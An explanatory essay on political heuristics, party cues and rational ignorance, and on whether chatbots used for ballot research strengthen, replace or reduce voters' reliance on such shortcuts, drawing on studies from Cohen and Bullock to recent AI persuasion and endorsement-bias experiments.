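# Groupthink, Heuristics and Low-Effort Political Judgement, and Whether AI Amplifies Them

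## What political shortcuts are and what amplification would mean

A political shortcut, or heuristic, is a simple rule for reaching a political judgement from a small part of the available information. Examples include voting for every candidate of one party, picking the familiar name and following a well-read friend's recommendation. Political scientists have debated for decades whether such rules let people who know little about politics choose sensibly. Since late 2022, voters have also been able to consult chatbots, conversational programs built on large language models, which learn to generate text from very large collections of writing. Chatbots might strengthen the old shortcuts, weaken them or replace them.

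American ballots show why voters want shortcuts. In 2024, according to ABC News' *Arizona's 2-page ballots could make for long lines on Election Day*, nine of Arizona's fifteen counties were moving to larger ballot papers with an average of 79 contests. Californians had 14 propositions to research in November 2026, and in Marketplace's *Using generative AI for election-related research* (2026), a reporter tried using three chatbots to research his own ballot.

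A voter who reaches the fortieth line of a long ballot, a seat on a water board, can go by party labels if the race has them. Otherwise, the voter can pick a name seen on lawn signs, text a friend who follows local politics, or leave the line blank. Another option is to photograph the ballot and ask a chatbot. *Who should I vote for?* (2026), a story that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes how Mia Taylor of Los Angeles County did this with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Claude at first declined to choose. Taylor, a liberal Democrat, then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic options. Claude replied with voter guides, a description of each race and, for mayor, advice to back the incumbent. By October, NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) had described voters doing much the same before the midterms.

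In the exchange with Claude, Taylor used several shortcuts that are much older than chatbots. Lau and Redlawsk (2001), in *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making*, sort voters' heuristics into five kinds: party, ideology, endorsements, opinion polls and the candidate's appearance. Taylor used ideology to choose the advisers, endorsements to choose the candidates, and a guess about who could win to make the final choice for mayor. Asking a chatbot may therefore be a shortcut of its own, a quicker way of applying the others, or, often, both.

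### Fast thinking, slow thinking and low effort

Psychologists usually explain heuristics with dual-process theory, the view that thinking is either fast and intuitive or slow and deliberate. As Thompson and colleagues (2018) summarise it, Type 1 (intuitive) processes run autonomously, need little mental capacity and are generally quicker. Type 2 (deliberate) processes tend to be slower and need working memory, the small store where a person holds and manipulates information for a few seconds.

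Older versions of the theory assigned each type a set of attributes, such as being conscious or unconscious, or controllable or not, but critics showed that these attributes don't always occur together. For example, a person can be conscious of a decision but not of the cue that swayed it. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, therefore separate the features that define the two types from those that usually accompany them. The essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* explains this revision, in which the use of working memory distinguishes the two types.

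The standard measure of willingness to deliberate is the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems whose intuitive answer is wrong. Frederick (2005) introduced it with three items in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and respondents must work out the price of the ball. The intuitive answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost only 90 cents more than the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents. Among 3,428 respondents, most of them American students, 33 per cent got none of the three items right and 17 per cent got all three. People who answered "10 cents" estimated that 92 per cent of others would solve the problem, while those who answered correctly estimated 62 per cent, presumably because they had noticed the tempting wrong answer themselves.

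The Cognitive Reflection Test is popular, but it is not clear exactly what it measures. *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* treats it as a measure of "miserly processing", the tendency to avoid mental effort, and sees an advantage in having people solve problems rather than describe themselves. But the problems also require arithmetic, so someone who reflects carefully but is bad at arithmetic can still fail them.

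A deeper problem with equating "intuitive" with "wrong" is that intuition and deliberation may produce the same answers. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, the psychologist Wim De Neys objects to the common assumption that each produces answers the other cannot. Thompson and colleagues found a counterexample. When people of high cognitive capacity were asked to base judgements on stereotypes, statistical information interfered, which suggests that the probabilities came to mind automatically for them.

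The effort behind a political judgement is distinct from its speed and accuracy. A low-effort judgement involves little search for information and little deliberation. Someone may decide, after careful thought, that the party label is good enough for the water board. Their judgement about the water board is still low-effort, and it may well be right.

### Rational ignorance

Why would anybody settle for so little effort in choosing a government? The economist Anthony Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, gave the answer that most later work starts from. Rational ignorance means staying uninformed because one vote is too unlikely to matter to repay the cost of learning. As a formula:

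net value of learning = (chance of deciding the election × benefit if the better side wins) − cost of learning

There are good estimates for the first term. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) combined state forecasts a week before the 2008 presidential election. They put the chance of one vote deciding the national result at about 1 in 10 million in the four states where a vote counted most (New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado), and at 1 in 60 million on average across the country.

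Now suppose that the better president is worth 10,000 dollars to the voter. Ten thousand dollars times 1 in 10 million is a tenth of a cent. At 20 dollars an hour, that pays for less than a fifth of a second of reading. To justify an hour of reading, the better president would have to be worth 200 million dollars to the voter. Even a tenth of a cent is too high unless the voter would otherwise have chosen wrongly. If the hour raises the chance of picking the better candidate from 70 to 90 per cent, it is worth a fifth of that amount.

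Downs concluded that ignorance of politics is not a sign of apathy. Most citizens would gain from a well-informed electorate, but each gets that gain whether or not they study politics themselves, so each has a reason to leave the studying to others. He made exceptions for people who enjoy politics, expect a very close race, want to sway other people's votes, or need the facts for lobbying. Everyone also picks up some information for free, from small talk or the car radio. But even free information takes time to absorb, and someone who gets a free three-page answer from a chatbot still has to spend time reading it.

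The main objection is that voters may count other people's benefit as well as their own. The philosopher Toby Ord proves in *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024) that in a single-level election whose result is not a foregone conclusion, the chance of casting the deciding vote cannot be much lower than one divided by the number of voters. In a town of 20,000 voters where the better mayor is worth 500 dollars to each, a selfish voter with a 1 in 20,000 chance of deciding the election would have an expected gain of two and a half cents. For a voter who counts everybody's gain, the total at stake would be 10 million dollars and the expected gain 500 dollars, which could easily justify an evening's reading.

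So the calculation explains well why selfish voters are uninformed, but it explains poorly why public-spirited voters are. Later theorists added a sense of civic duty to the formula, but this does not solve the problem. Duty is a better explanation of why people vote than of why they would study first, since a conscientious citizen can fulfil it by guessing on the ballot.

Chatbots affect the last term, the effort of getting information. Downs's rule is that a person should keep learning as long as the next piece of information is worth more than the effort of getting it. If each piece takes less effort, more pieces are worth getting, and the voter should learn more. But many people seem to read only until they feel they know enough, so getting information faster would let them stop sooner. Suppose a proposition takes ten minutes to study with the official guide and five with a chatbot. A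 voter who used to study two propositions in twenty minutes might now study four in the same time, or study the same two in ten minutes.

Ash, Galletta and Opocher, in *BallotBot*, found signs of both. In October 2024 they recruited 1,463 California voters and randomly gave each either the state's official guide in digital form or a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, that drew its answers from that guide. On questions that required reading deep into the guide, chatbot users learned more with less effort, answering 18 per cent more accurately and in 10 per cent less time. On a question they had named as important to their vote, they spent 80 per cent longer than the guide group, and they were 73 per cent more likely to go on to other propositions. A week later, in a quiz without either tool, the two groups scored the same.

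The experiment is careful, but its conditions favoured the chatbot. The researchers supplied a vetted source and a reason to ask questions, and a voter at home may have neither. The stories in The Philadelphia Inquirer are more about saving effort. Rikki Powers, a Democrat in Baltimore, recalled researching for about 20 hours before the previous election, but this time spent one hour with Claude and checked some of the links. Chris Johnson, a Georgia libertarian, asked ChatGPT which candidate was the most libertarian and "felt a bit lazy for not doing more".

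### The dispute over low-information voting

If most people will not study, a great deal hangs on how well they choose without studying.

Optimists argue that voters can choose well with little political knowledge. Samuel Popkin called this low-information rationality in *The Reasoning Voter* (1991). In his best-known example, President Gerald Ford bit into a tamale without removing the husk in 1976, and Mexican-American voters could infer from this how little he knew about them. Arthur Lupia studied five rival insurance measures on California's 1988 ballot and found that voters who knew little about the contents, but knew the insurance industry's position, voted much as well-informed voters did. Random errors can also cancel out across a large electorate. If only a tenth of voters know which of two candidates is better and the rest toss a coin, the better candidate wins by 55 to 45. On this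 view, the electorate as a whole only needs to act as if it were informed. Ilya Somin accepts that standard in *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss*, even though he thinks voter ignorance does serious harm.

The pessimists reply that the errors are not random. In the coin-tossing example, the result is reversed if the uninformed favour the worse candidate by 56 to 44. Philip Converse reported in 1964 that many Americans had no real opinion on major issues and gave answers that wandered from one interview to the next. The optimists could accept that, but Bryan Caplan's objection is harder for them to answer. He argues that if one vote hardly ever matters, a comforting false belief does the voter no harm, so people will indulge the same comforting beliefs, about foreign trade for instance. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that most people vote out of group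 identity and party loyalty and work out their reasons afterwards. Bartels had earlier shown that otherwise similar people have different political preferences depending on how much they know, which should not happen if shortcuts fully make up for missing knowledge.

Lau and Redlawsk tested this directly in a mock presidential campaign that let them track what each participant looked up. Nearly everyone used heuristics at times, and more so when the choice was complex. Heuristics generally raised the chance of a correct vote, meaning the vote a person would cast if fully informed, among participants who knew a lot about politics, but lowered it among novices. The study is limited by its simulated campaign and by its reliance on the researchers' own estimates of which votes were correct. Still, the result helps explain both camps' evidence. For example, using an endorsement well takes some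 political knowledge, because the voter has to know what the endorsing group wants.

A chatbot might also differ from the older shortcuts in how much it helps novices. Novices are badly placed to use an endorsement, and the people who know least are also the least likely to open a voter guide, as Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* notes. A chatbot can explain who the endorsing group is. Ash and colleagues found that their chatbot made information seem easier to get for people who started out knowing less, but only when they also learned how well they had done with it. That condition makes the result weak evidence, though it runs in the opposite direction to the pattern for heuristics.

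### Party-following, conformity and groupthink

People often run together three ways of going along with others. Rent control, which was on California's 2024 ballot, will do to separate them.

A party cue is information about which party or party leader supports a policy or candidate. A voter who supports rent control because the Democratic Party supports it is following a party cue, and can do so without knowing what the neighbours think. Conformity is changing one's stated or private judgement to match other people's. A tenant who privately favours rent control but tells a table of landlords that it is a bad idea has conformed, regardless of anyone's party. Groupthink, a term from the psychologist Irving Janis, occurs when a cohesive group making a decision together pursues agreement at the expense of critical appraisal. The staff of a rent-control campaign might fall into it if nobody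 wants to say that the polling looks bad.

The difference matters because a chatbot would play a different role in each case, so an experiment on one provides little evidence about the other two. It can tell the solitary voter what the party's position is, or give that voter reasons to depart from it. It can report what most people think, or be one more voice that agrees. In the campaign office, it might write up the consensus or, if someone asks, the case against it.

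### What counts as amplification

To say that AI amplifies a shortcut is to make a comparison with what the same people would have done without AI. There are three ways for the claim to be true:

1. People use the shortcut more often.
2. The errors it leads to are larger, or people hold them with more confidence.
3. The errors are more alike from one person to the next, so that they no longer cancel out.

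Evidence on the second test already conflicts. Voters interviewed by the press said that AI let them vote with more confidence, and one Californian, Robert Siebelink, called a session of under half an hour "the most informed voting that I have ever done". Interviews cannot establish whether that confidence was justified. In the BallotBot experiment, which could check answers for correctness, chatbot users were about half as likely as guide readers to be highly confident in a wrong answer.

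The third test matters because so many people consult the same few systems. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, warned in 2024 that even weak biases in widely used models could shift the distribution of political beliefs. They also saw an opportunity, since a widely used model that answers even-handedly exposes all its users to a range of legitimate opinion. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, said in the Inquirer's story that current tools probably have a non-ideological bias, favouring candidates who are vocal in the local press and on social media because their views are easier to find.

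Most disagreements about amplification are likely to be about what voters would have done without AI. "It is important to think about what is the alternative," Velez said, and few voters will spend hours in a county clerk's office. Siebelink, Powers and Taylor used Claude in much the same way, but whether it amplified shortcuts depends on what each would otherwise have done. Siebelink faced 61 candidates for governor. If he would otherwise have gone by the party label and a half-remembered name, then a conversation about his values replaced that shortcut with one that used more information. Powers's alternative was 20 hours of reading, so for him Claude replaced research with a summary. Taylor might have looked up the progressive voter guides herself, in which case Claude saved her some typing and changed little else.

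Replacement is therefore distinct from amplification. When a voter stops going by party and starts going by whatever the chatbot recommends, the party shortcut weakens and deference to the chatbot replaces it. The new shortcut may be better or worse than the old. In reduction, the voter relies less on any shortcut because the chatbot has made it easy to look at the actual proposals. Replacement and reduction can look identical to an observer, since in both the voter has stopped following the party line. To tell them apart, a researcher has to find out whether the voter would notice if the chatbot's answer were wrong.

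The tests can also give conflicting results. Suppose everyone in a county asks a different friend which candidate for judge to vote for and follows the advice, and in every race three friends in ten name the worse candidate. The better candidate still wins every race, by 70 to 30. Now suppose they all ask the same chatbot instead, and it names the worse candidate in one race out of ten. The average voter gets much better advice, but the county now elects the worse candidate in one race out of ten.

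## Taking positions from one's party

Whether a chatbot can replace the party as a shortcut for forming political opinions depends partly on why people follow their party. Political scientists have two main explanations, which Robison (2021) compares in *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*.

On one account, a party cue substitutes for missing information. Voters trust a party that wants broadly the same things they do, so if it backs a bill, they can infer that the bill probably serves those goals without reading it. On another account, following the party expresses a group identity. Supporters adopt its positions to keep their standing in the group, and they defend the group against outsiders. A Republican, for example, backs a bill because other Republicans do and finds reasons for it afterwards.

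The two accounts differ on what should happen when a voter learns more or thinks harder. For example, a Democrat might know only that most Democrats support a new sales tax. On the first account, a clear description of the tax should weaken the party cue, because she no longer has to guess what the tax would do. Careful thought should weaken it too, since someone willing to work through the details has less need of the cue. On the second account, voters use the details to defend the party's position, and careful thinkers are better at this, so the cue should stay as strong or get stronger.

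Attempts to decide between the accounts have given inconsistent results. In *Understanding Partisan Cue Receptivity*, Bakker, Lelkes and Malka found only mixed support, varying by study and measure, for the idea that cues work best on people who combine a strong party identity with high cognitive resources. They still concluded that people who follow cues are more often using their cognitive resources to express an identity than compensating for a lack of those resources.

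Robison tested the first account differently, by giving partisans a reason to distrust their party. In three experiments, with 1,013, 1,582 and 2,460 American partisans, some participants read that their party supported a proposal on air traffic control or taxes. Others also read a hint that lobbyists or donors had influenced the party. The hint should make people less likely to follow the party's cue if they do so because they trust its aims, but they should disregard the hint if they follow out of loyalty.

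On average the hint did put them off, which favours the first account. But it did so even when the position was typical of the party or the lobbyists were its usual allies, cases in which a voter using the party as a shortcut still had good reason to trust it. The partisans also still thought their party's arguments were better. Perhaps they disliked the idea of leaders serving themselves, a third explanation that Robison considers.

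### Two welfare policies with swapped endorsements

The classic evidence that party can override a policy's content comes from four studies by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, published as *Party Over Policy* (2003). In the first, students who believed they were in a study of memory for current events read what looked like a newspaper report on a state welfare proposal.

Half of the participants read about a generous policy that paid a family with one child almost $800 a month, plus $200 for each additional child. It also offered full medical insurance, $2,000 in food stamps, help with housing and day care, job training and two years of college tuition. Benefits lasted up to eight years, with a guaranteed job at the end. The other half read about a stringent policy that paid $250 a month, plus $50 for each additional child, covered only part of the family's medical insurance and ended permanently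 after 18 months. No real American programme at the time was more generous than the first or harsher than the second.

The report also stated which party was in favour. In one version, 95 per cent of Democrats and 10 per cent of Republicans in the House of Representatives supported the policy. In the other, the figures were reversed. Both versions included invented quotations from politicians on each side to support the figures. The participants, 48 liberals and 31 conservatives whom Cohen had picked for their strong views, rated the policy from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

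| Party in favour | Policy | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Generous | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Democrats | Stringent | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Republicans | Generous | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Republicans | Stringent | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals liked the harsh policy with Democratic support far better than the lavish one with Republican support, and conservatives did the reverse. Oddly, both groups also tended to rate a policy higher when it went against the reputation of the party supporting it, so they had evidently noticed the policies' content.

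The second study added a comparison group that read about a policy without being told where the parties stood. All 54 participants were liberals. Those who weren't told the parties' positions preferred the generous policy, by 4.75 to 3.31. When Democrats backed the stringent policy and Republicans the generous one, participants preferred the stringent policy, by 5.00 to 3.20. Students who rated themselves as knowledgeable about welfare followed the party just as much as the others. That would count against the idea that cues substitute for knowledge, but splitting 54 people by condition and by knowledge leaves about seven in each group, too few to rule out a difference.

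The third study checked whether students stopped reading once they saw the party's name. Its 31 conservatives saw both policies side by side, and their preferences again flipped from the stringent policy to the generous one when Republicans backed it. Students who knew the parties' positions said they had read the report about as closely as the others (6.29 against 5.85 out of 7) and recalled about as many details (9.82 against 10.14). They listed somewhat fewer thoughts (6.46 against 7.50). Cohen treats that as no difference, though a study with 28 usable participants could easily miss a real one. The fourth study is more reassuring, because its 49 participants listed slightly more thoughts when they knew the parties' positions.

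A party cue can change people's positions even if it doesn't stop them reading. In the fourth study, liberal students read a report on a job-training programme for people on welfare, and half of them were told that Democrats opposed the programme. Average support was 3.67 in that half and 4.97 in the other. The students then wrote editorials, which they thought would go to an institute that advised policymakers. Of those given the cue, 71 per cent wrote against the programme, whereas 76 per cent of the others wrote in favour.

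The party's position also changed what students took the policy to be. Those without the cue imagined a programme that would help poor people to "find employment and support themselves", while many of those with it imagined one that would "dump beneficiaries into menial labor". A harsh programme appeared in 16 per cent of the first group's editorials and 54 per cent of the second's. Students who knew that the Democrats opposed the policy also wrote less about personal responsibility and more about the need for direct relief.

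Cohen interprets this as group influence operating through careful thought, which fits the identity account. But a sensible person using their party's position as a shortcut might respond in roughly the same way. The report left open how good the jobs would be, so a liberal who learned that Democrats opposed a scheme to put poor people into work could reasonably infer that the jobs were bad.

The students thought party lawmakers influenced them less than other people. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants in the fourth study rated this influence at 3.43 for themselves, 5.24 for the average Democrat at their school and 5.61 for the average Republican. Those who had seen the cue said they relied more on the programme's details than did those who had not. Embarrassment probably doesn't explain these answers, because 29 students in a follow-up to the second study answered similarly when they responded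 anonymously, in sealed envelopes. Voters' own accounts of whether a party or a chatbot swayed them are therefore weak evidence.

The results may not generalise to most voters. The participants were undergraduates with unusually firm views, and in three of the studies they expected a memory test, which gave them a reason to read closely that most voters lack. They were also told both that one party supported the policy and that the other opposed it, so they may have been rejecting the other side as much as following their own. Cohen acknowledges that content could have outweighed party if the policies had been different. Liberals might, for example, refuse to follow Democrats who wanted to abolish all state and federal assistance.

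### When the content of a policy counts

In much larger experiments by the political scientist John Bullock, a policy's content influenced people's views more than the parties' positions did. The online appendix to his *Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate* (2011) reproduces the invented news story from the first experiment, about a vote in Wisconsin on Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. The bill expanded coverage in some versions and cut it in others. Some readers learned nothing about how the parties voted. Others read that 80 of 89 Democrats had voted for the bill and 62 of 69 Republicans against it, or that the same numbers had voted the opposite way.

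The two experiments included 2,473 and 3,713 American adults. Switching the policy from expansion to cuts moved their attitudes by 21 to 28 per cent of the length of the scale, while reversing the party cues moved them by 9 to 11 per cent. On this measure, one step on a five-point scale counts as 25 per cent. Party cues did not stop people from taking in the content. Bullock puts the effects in Cohen's studies at 15 to 21 per cent for the policy and 25 to 43 per cent for the party.

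Part of the gap probably comes from the participants, since Cohen chose students at the political extremes. Another part may come from how much the participants read about the policy. Ten of the 16 paragraphs in Bullock's story dealt with the policy, including co-payments and eligibility, compared with one or two in Cohen's reports, so Bullock's participants had more information for judging it.

Bullock's appendix also lists eleven earlier articles, six of which allow a comparison of policy and party effects. Their results differ. In an experiment with 4,019 adults, published by Adam Berinsky in 2009, changing both parties' positions from opposing to supporting a military intervention in South Korea raised support by 12 to 22 per cent of the scale. Changing the stated reasons and likely casualties moved it by 5 to 12 per cent. In a 1993 study by Wendy Rahn, candidates' issue positions shifted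 attitudes by 11 to 14 per cent when the candidates had no party labels, but by only 1 to 6 per cent when they did.

In two studies from 1992, Ellen Riggle and colleagues asked students to judge political candidates. When students judged a single candidate, changing the voting record moved their approval by 23 per cent, while changing the party moved it by 3 per cent. When they compared two candidates, the voting records moved approval by only 1 or 2 per cent and the party moved it by 10 per cent. Comparing two records takes more work than reading one, and Lau and Redlawsk likewise found that people rely more on heuristics when a choice is complex.

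Whether party or policy matters more depends on how much the researcher varies each, how much information participants see, and how hard the comparison is. The evidence does rule out the strongest reading of Cohen's studies, which is that policy content stops mattering once people know where their party stands.

An experiment on 24 policy issues supports the same conclusion. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* tested 48 messages containing arguments and evidence, sometimes alongside an opposing position from the reader's own party leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden. The leader's position often changed people's views more than the message did. But the message was just as persuasive when the leader's opposing position was included, as if readers were adding together two separate pieces of information.

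### More information or more thought

If the two effects simply add up, a good argument can move voters away from their party's position without reducing the party's influence on them. Other information may reduce that influence. Researchers writing for the London School of Economics (LSE, 2019) described Democrats who would favor either sales taxes or income taxes, depending on which their party supported. They stopped following the party on this choice once they learned that sales taxes are regressive, meaning that they take a larger share of income from poorer people. Party cues also mattered less on policies whose ideological direction was obvious from the start. Such information lets voters see for themselves which side fits their values, instead of relying on the party's position to work that out.

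The effects of information and effort are hard to separate outside an experiment, because people who like to think about politics also tend to know more about it. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay, 2026, *Political Psychology*) reports two large experiments designed to separate them. According to *Policy over party* (2026), a summary by the NOMIS Foundation, a research funder, some of the American adults who took part received factual details about a policy, while others faced conditions that demanded more mental effort. The details weakened the influence of party cues, but the extra effort did not.

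The finding about information supports the view of cues as substitutes for missing knowledge. The finding about effort fits neither account neatly, since hard thinking should weaken cues under one and might strengthen them under the other. Effort alone may do so little because a voter who knows only that Democrats support a water bond can think about it for an hour and still know nothing else. Thinking harder will help if it leads the voter to look something up, or if the voter already has details to think about.

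Identity could still contribute to the information effect. The NOMIS Foundation notes that some people may search policy details for hints about what their own group would want. For example, a Democrat who hears that a tax is regressive also learns that it is the sort of tax Democrats usually oppose. The strength of the effect also varied by issue, so the details of one policy may influence opinion much more than those of another.

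"Low-effort" is therefore a misleading label for party-following, and "low-information" would be more accurate. People who follow their party often search for little information, but they can still think carefully. Cohen's students read closely, remembered the details and wrote editorials for the side their party had taken. Telling citizens what ballot measures would do might therefore loosen party loyalty more than urging them to think harder, which would probably have little effect.

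### When the chatbot gets a party label

Chatbots can make policy information easier to get, as BallotBot did in California, so on this evidence they should reduce voters' reliance on party cues. A voter who can find out in a minute what a bond measure pays for has less need to know who supports it.

The same voter could instead use that minute to ask what the Democrats recommend, which is close to what Mia Taylor did when she asked Claude for the views of progressive groups. A chatbot is as good at finding cues as at replacing them, and which it does depends largely on what the voter asks.

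Chatbots may also come to look partisan, and in the United States this has already begun. President Trump has called AI "woke" and signed an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government, and campaigners on the left have urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested how such attacks affect a chatbot's influence.

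Their experiment ran in December 2025 and January 2026 with 2,144 Americans. Each participant held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant then had a three-round conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view while staying truthful.

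Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank screen. Another quarter read that AI models can have biases, in no particular political direction, and that companies try to correct them. The third group read a mild warning that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the party they opposed. The last group read a stronger warning, which also suggested that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had ties to that party. In this group, Democrats also saw a photograph of Altman beside Trump, and Republicans saw one of him beside the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi.

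Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people shown the blank screen, by 0.93 among those given the light warning and by 0.86 among those given the strong one. The warnings therefore cut persuasion by 23 and 28 per cent, though the plausible range for the strong warning is 16 to 40 per cent. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4 to 22.1 per cent. Both partisan warnings also reduced persuasion more than the message about bias in general, so people were reacting to the suggestion that the chatbot was on the other side, not just to doubts about its reliability.

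DiGiuseppe and Robison then examined the conversations and found that participants who saw the strong warning wrote more and argued more. Word counts measure the first directly, but the second relies on another language model, GPT-5 mini, which compared the transcripts in pairs. If the warning had worked as a simple shortcut ("it's biased, ignore it"), participants should have written less and dismissed the arguments. As in Cohen's studies, a party cue changed the direction of people's effort without reducing it, which looks more like defending a group than saving time.

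The warnings weakened the persuasion, but more than 70 per cent of it remained even when people had read a warning just before the conversation. Years of similar messages from party leaders might weaken it further, or people might get used to them. Most participants who saw the blank screen did not yet have strong opinions about ChatGPT's politics, though Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it biased against them. The warnings increased that suspicion in both parties, and their effect on persuasion did not differ significantly by party.

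The strong warning also made people less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. That may matter more than the chatbot becoming less persuasive, because it can't inform people who avoid it. *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* (Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) suggests that many people already group AI with the other side's media.

The researchers showed 2,011 Americans five pairs of invented Facebook posts with news headlines. Each post's source was Fox News (popular with Republicans), MSNBC (popular with Democrats), the more neutral CBS News, or "AI News", a made-up outlet that supposedly published stories without human involvement. The posts also varied in topic, the headline's political slant, author and number of likes. Half the participants picked the more trustworthy post in each pair, and the other half picked the one they would rather read.

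"AI News" did about as badly as the opposing side's outlets, although the researchers had expected it to fall between the two sides because people often describe algorithms as neutral. Participants chose a post from their own side's outlet as the more trustworthy one 64 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for "AI News" and 40 per cent for the other side's outlet. For choosing what to read, the figures were 58, 45 and 42 per cent. With the other features of the posts held constant, the gap in trust between a like-minded outlet and "AI News" was 15 percentage points. CBS also did better than "AI News". The pattern held for both infrastructure and divisive topics such as abortion, even among people who generally trusted AI.

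Labelling a source as AI therefore did not lead people to treat it as neutral. Although they distrusted the automated newsroom as much as the other party's channel, their reasons may have differed. People may avoid the channel because of its politics and the newsroom because they expect mistakes. An unknown outlet that advertises having no human staff also differs from a chatbot that someone has chosen to consult. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people who did talk to a chatbot often changed their minds, even after a warning. Party loyalty may therefore limit AI's influence more when people choose a source than once they have started talking to a chatbot.

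### Language models and other people's endorsements

Language models also react to endorsements. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) ran a study similar to Cohen's first on four models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek Chat. Each model scored two dull technical proposals from 0 to 100, one for a shared digital customs platform and one for a shared system for reporting cyber incidents. Only the supposed supporter changed, and it was either the United States, the European Union, China or Russia.

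GPT-5 gave the proposals an average score of 80.5 with American support, 66.6 with Chinese support and 63.2 with Russian support. Gemini's averages were 85.0, 49.9 and 36.2 respectively. Claude also gave lower scores when China or Russia supported the proposals, while DeepSeek, the only Chinese model, scored them similarly whichever country supported them. When the models had to justify their scores, DeepSeek began to give much lower scores to proposals with Chinese or Russian support, and Gemini still marked them down, but by less. Asking for reasons did not reliably remove the effect of the endorsement, much as extra effort did not remove it in people.

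The models' justifications resemble the editorials Cohen's students wrote. The models wrote about credibility and coordination when Western countries supported a cyber-reporting platform, but raised worries about surveillance and data security when China or Russia supported the same platform. Some of those worries are reasonable, since the safety of such a system depends partly on who runs it. The experiment had only ten runs for each combination of policy and supporter, and the supporters were countries rather than parties, so it does not establish that a chatbot would rate a ballot measure lower because Republicans support it.

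*Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that is closer to party politics. Six models played a typical, left-leaning or right-leaning social media user and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine and excerpts from news articles. On plain tweets, the left-leaning and right-leaning roles averaged almost the same, 3.36 and 3.43. On tweets with slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear, the left-leaning role averaged 2.41 and the right-leaning role 3.43. The gap also widened for news excerpts, from about 0.2 without such language to 0.5 with it.

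These were small models that anyone can download, far less capable than the chatbots most voters use, and the researchers had told them which side to take. But voters also tell chatbots which side they are on, as Taylor did in effect when she asked for progressive groups. If larger models behave the same way, a voter who has done so may ask only about a measure and still get an answer that depends more on the party than on the measure.

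## Choosing candidates by endorsements, looks and stereotypes

Voters go by endorsements, looks and stereotypes when party labels can't help them choose, as in a primary between two Democrats or a race for judge on a ballot that lists no parties. Lau and Redlawsk explain how each of their five heuristics saves effort and how it can mislead.

Voters use party and ideology as stereotypes. A voter who learns that a candidate is a Republican, or a conservative, can assume that she favours low taxes and opposes abortion. The assumption about abortion would be wrong for Christine Whitman, a pro-choice Republican and former governor of New Jersey. A voter can use an endorsement knowing only which candidate a group supports and whether they like the group, but it can mislead them if the group chose the candidate for a different reason than the voter supposes.

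Voters can use polls to judge viability, a candidate's chance of winning. Ignoring the two weakest of four candidates halves the reading, but a voter who stops at an acceptable front-runner may never find someone better. Judging candidates by appearance takes the least effort. A photograph immediately shows a candidate's gender, race and approximate age, and even people who know nothing about politics have practised judging faces all their lives.

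### Recording what voters look up

Most earlier studies inferred that people had used a heuristic from its apparent effect on their opinions, but Lau and Redlawsk's mock campaign recorded what people looked up. Labels such as "Walker's stand on defense spending" scrolled down a computer screen, six at a time. Participants could click on a label to open the item, but the list kept moving while they read. The kinds of information appeared in the same proportions as in newspaper coverage of the 1988 presidential race. Occasionally, a 20-second advertisement filled the screen. Participants voted in a primary after about 22 minutes and in a general election after another 12.

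The 657 participants in the four experiments ranged in age from 18 to 84, and none was in college at the time. Participants counted as relying on endorsements if they opened them as soon as they appeared and opened most of them. Over 90 per cent of participants opened at least two items for each heuristic, and 43 per cent of all the items they opened related to one of the five heuristics. But Lau and Redlawsk point out that random clicking would have produced much the same figure, because such items were so common.

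In a later test, participants who relied on party, ideology or endorsements were more accurate about candidate positions they had never looked up. This is better evidence that people were using the items as shortcuts.

People did not always use shortcuts more when the choice was harder. They used all five shortcuts more with the scrolling screen than with a fixed grid of information, which was easier to search. But they used endorsements and polls less in a primary with four candidates than in one with two, although four are harder to compare.

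Heavy use of heuristics was associated with a 20 per cent higher probability of voting correctly among politically sophisticated participants and an almost 21 per cent lower probability among the rest. This comparison covers only party, ideology and endorsements. It leaves out poll results, which were of little use because the experiment needed candidates who were roughly level in the polls, and the candidates' looks, which varied too little to matter much. The experiment did not assign participants to use heuristics, so some novices may have turned to them because they were already confused. In that case, the heuristics didn't cause all of the errors.

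Still, experts learn more than novices from a label such as "liberal", as they do from an endorsement. Chatbots may narrow that gap. Atkinson and Saproza (2026) calculated in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* that following a chatbot's advice would have most helped German voters who were less interested in politics.

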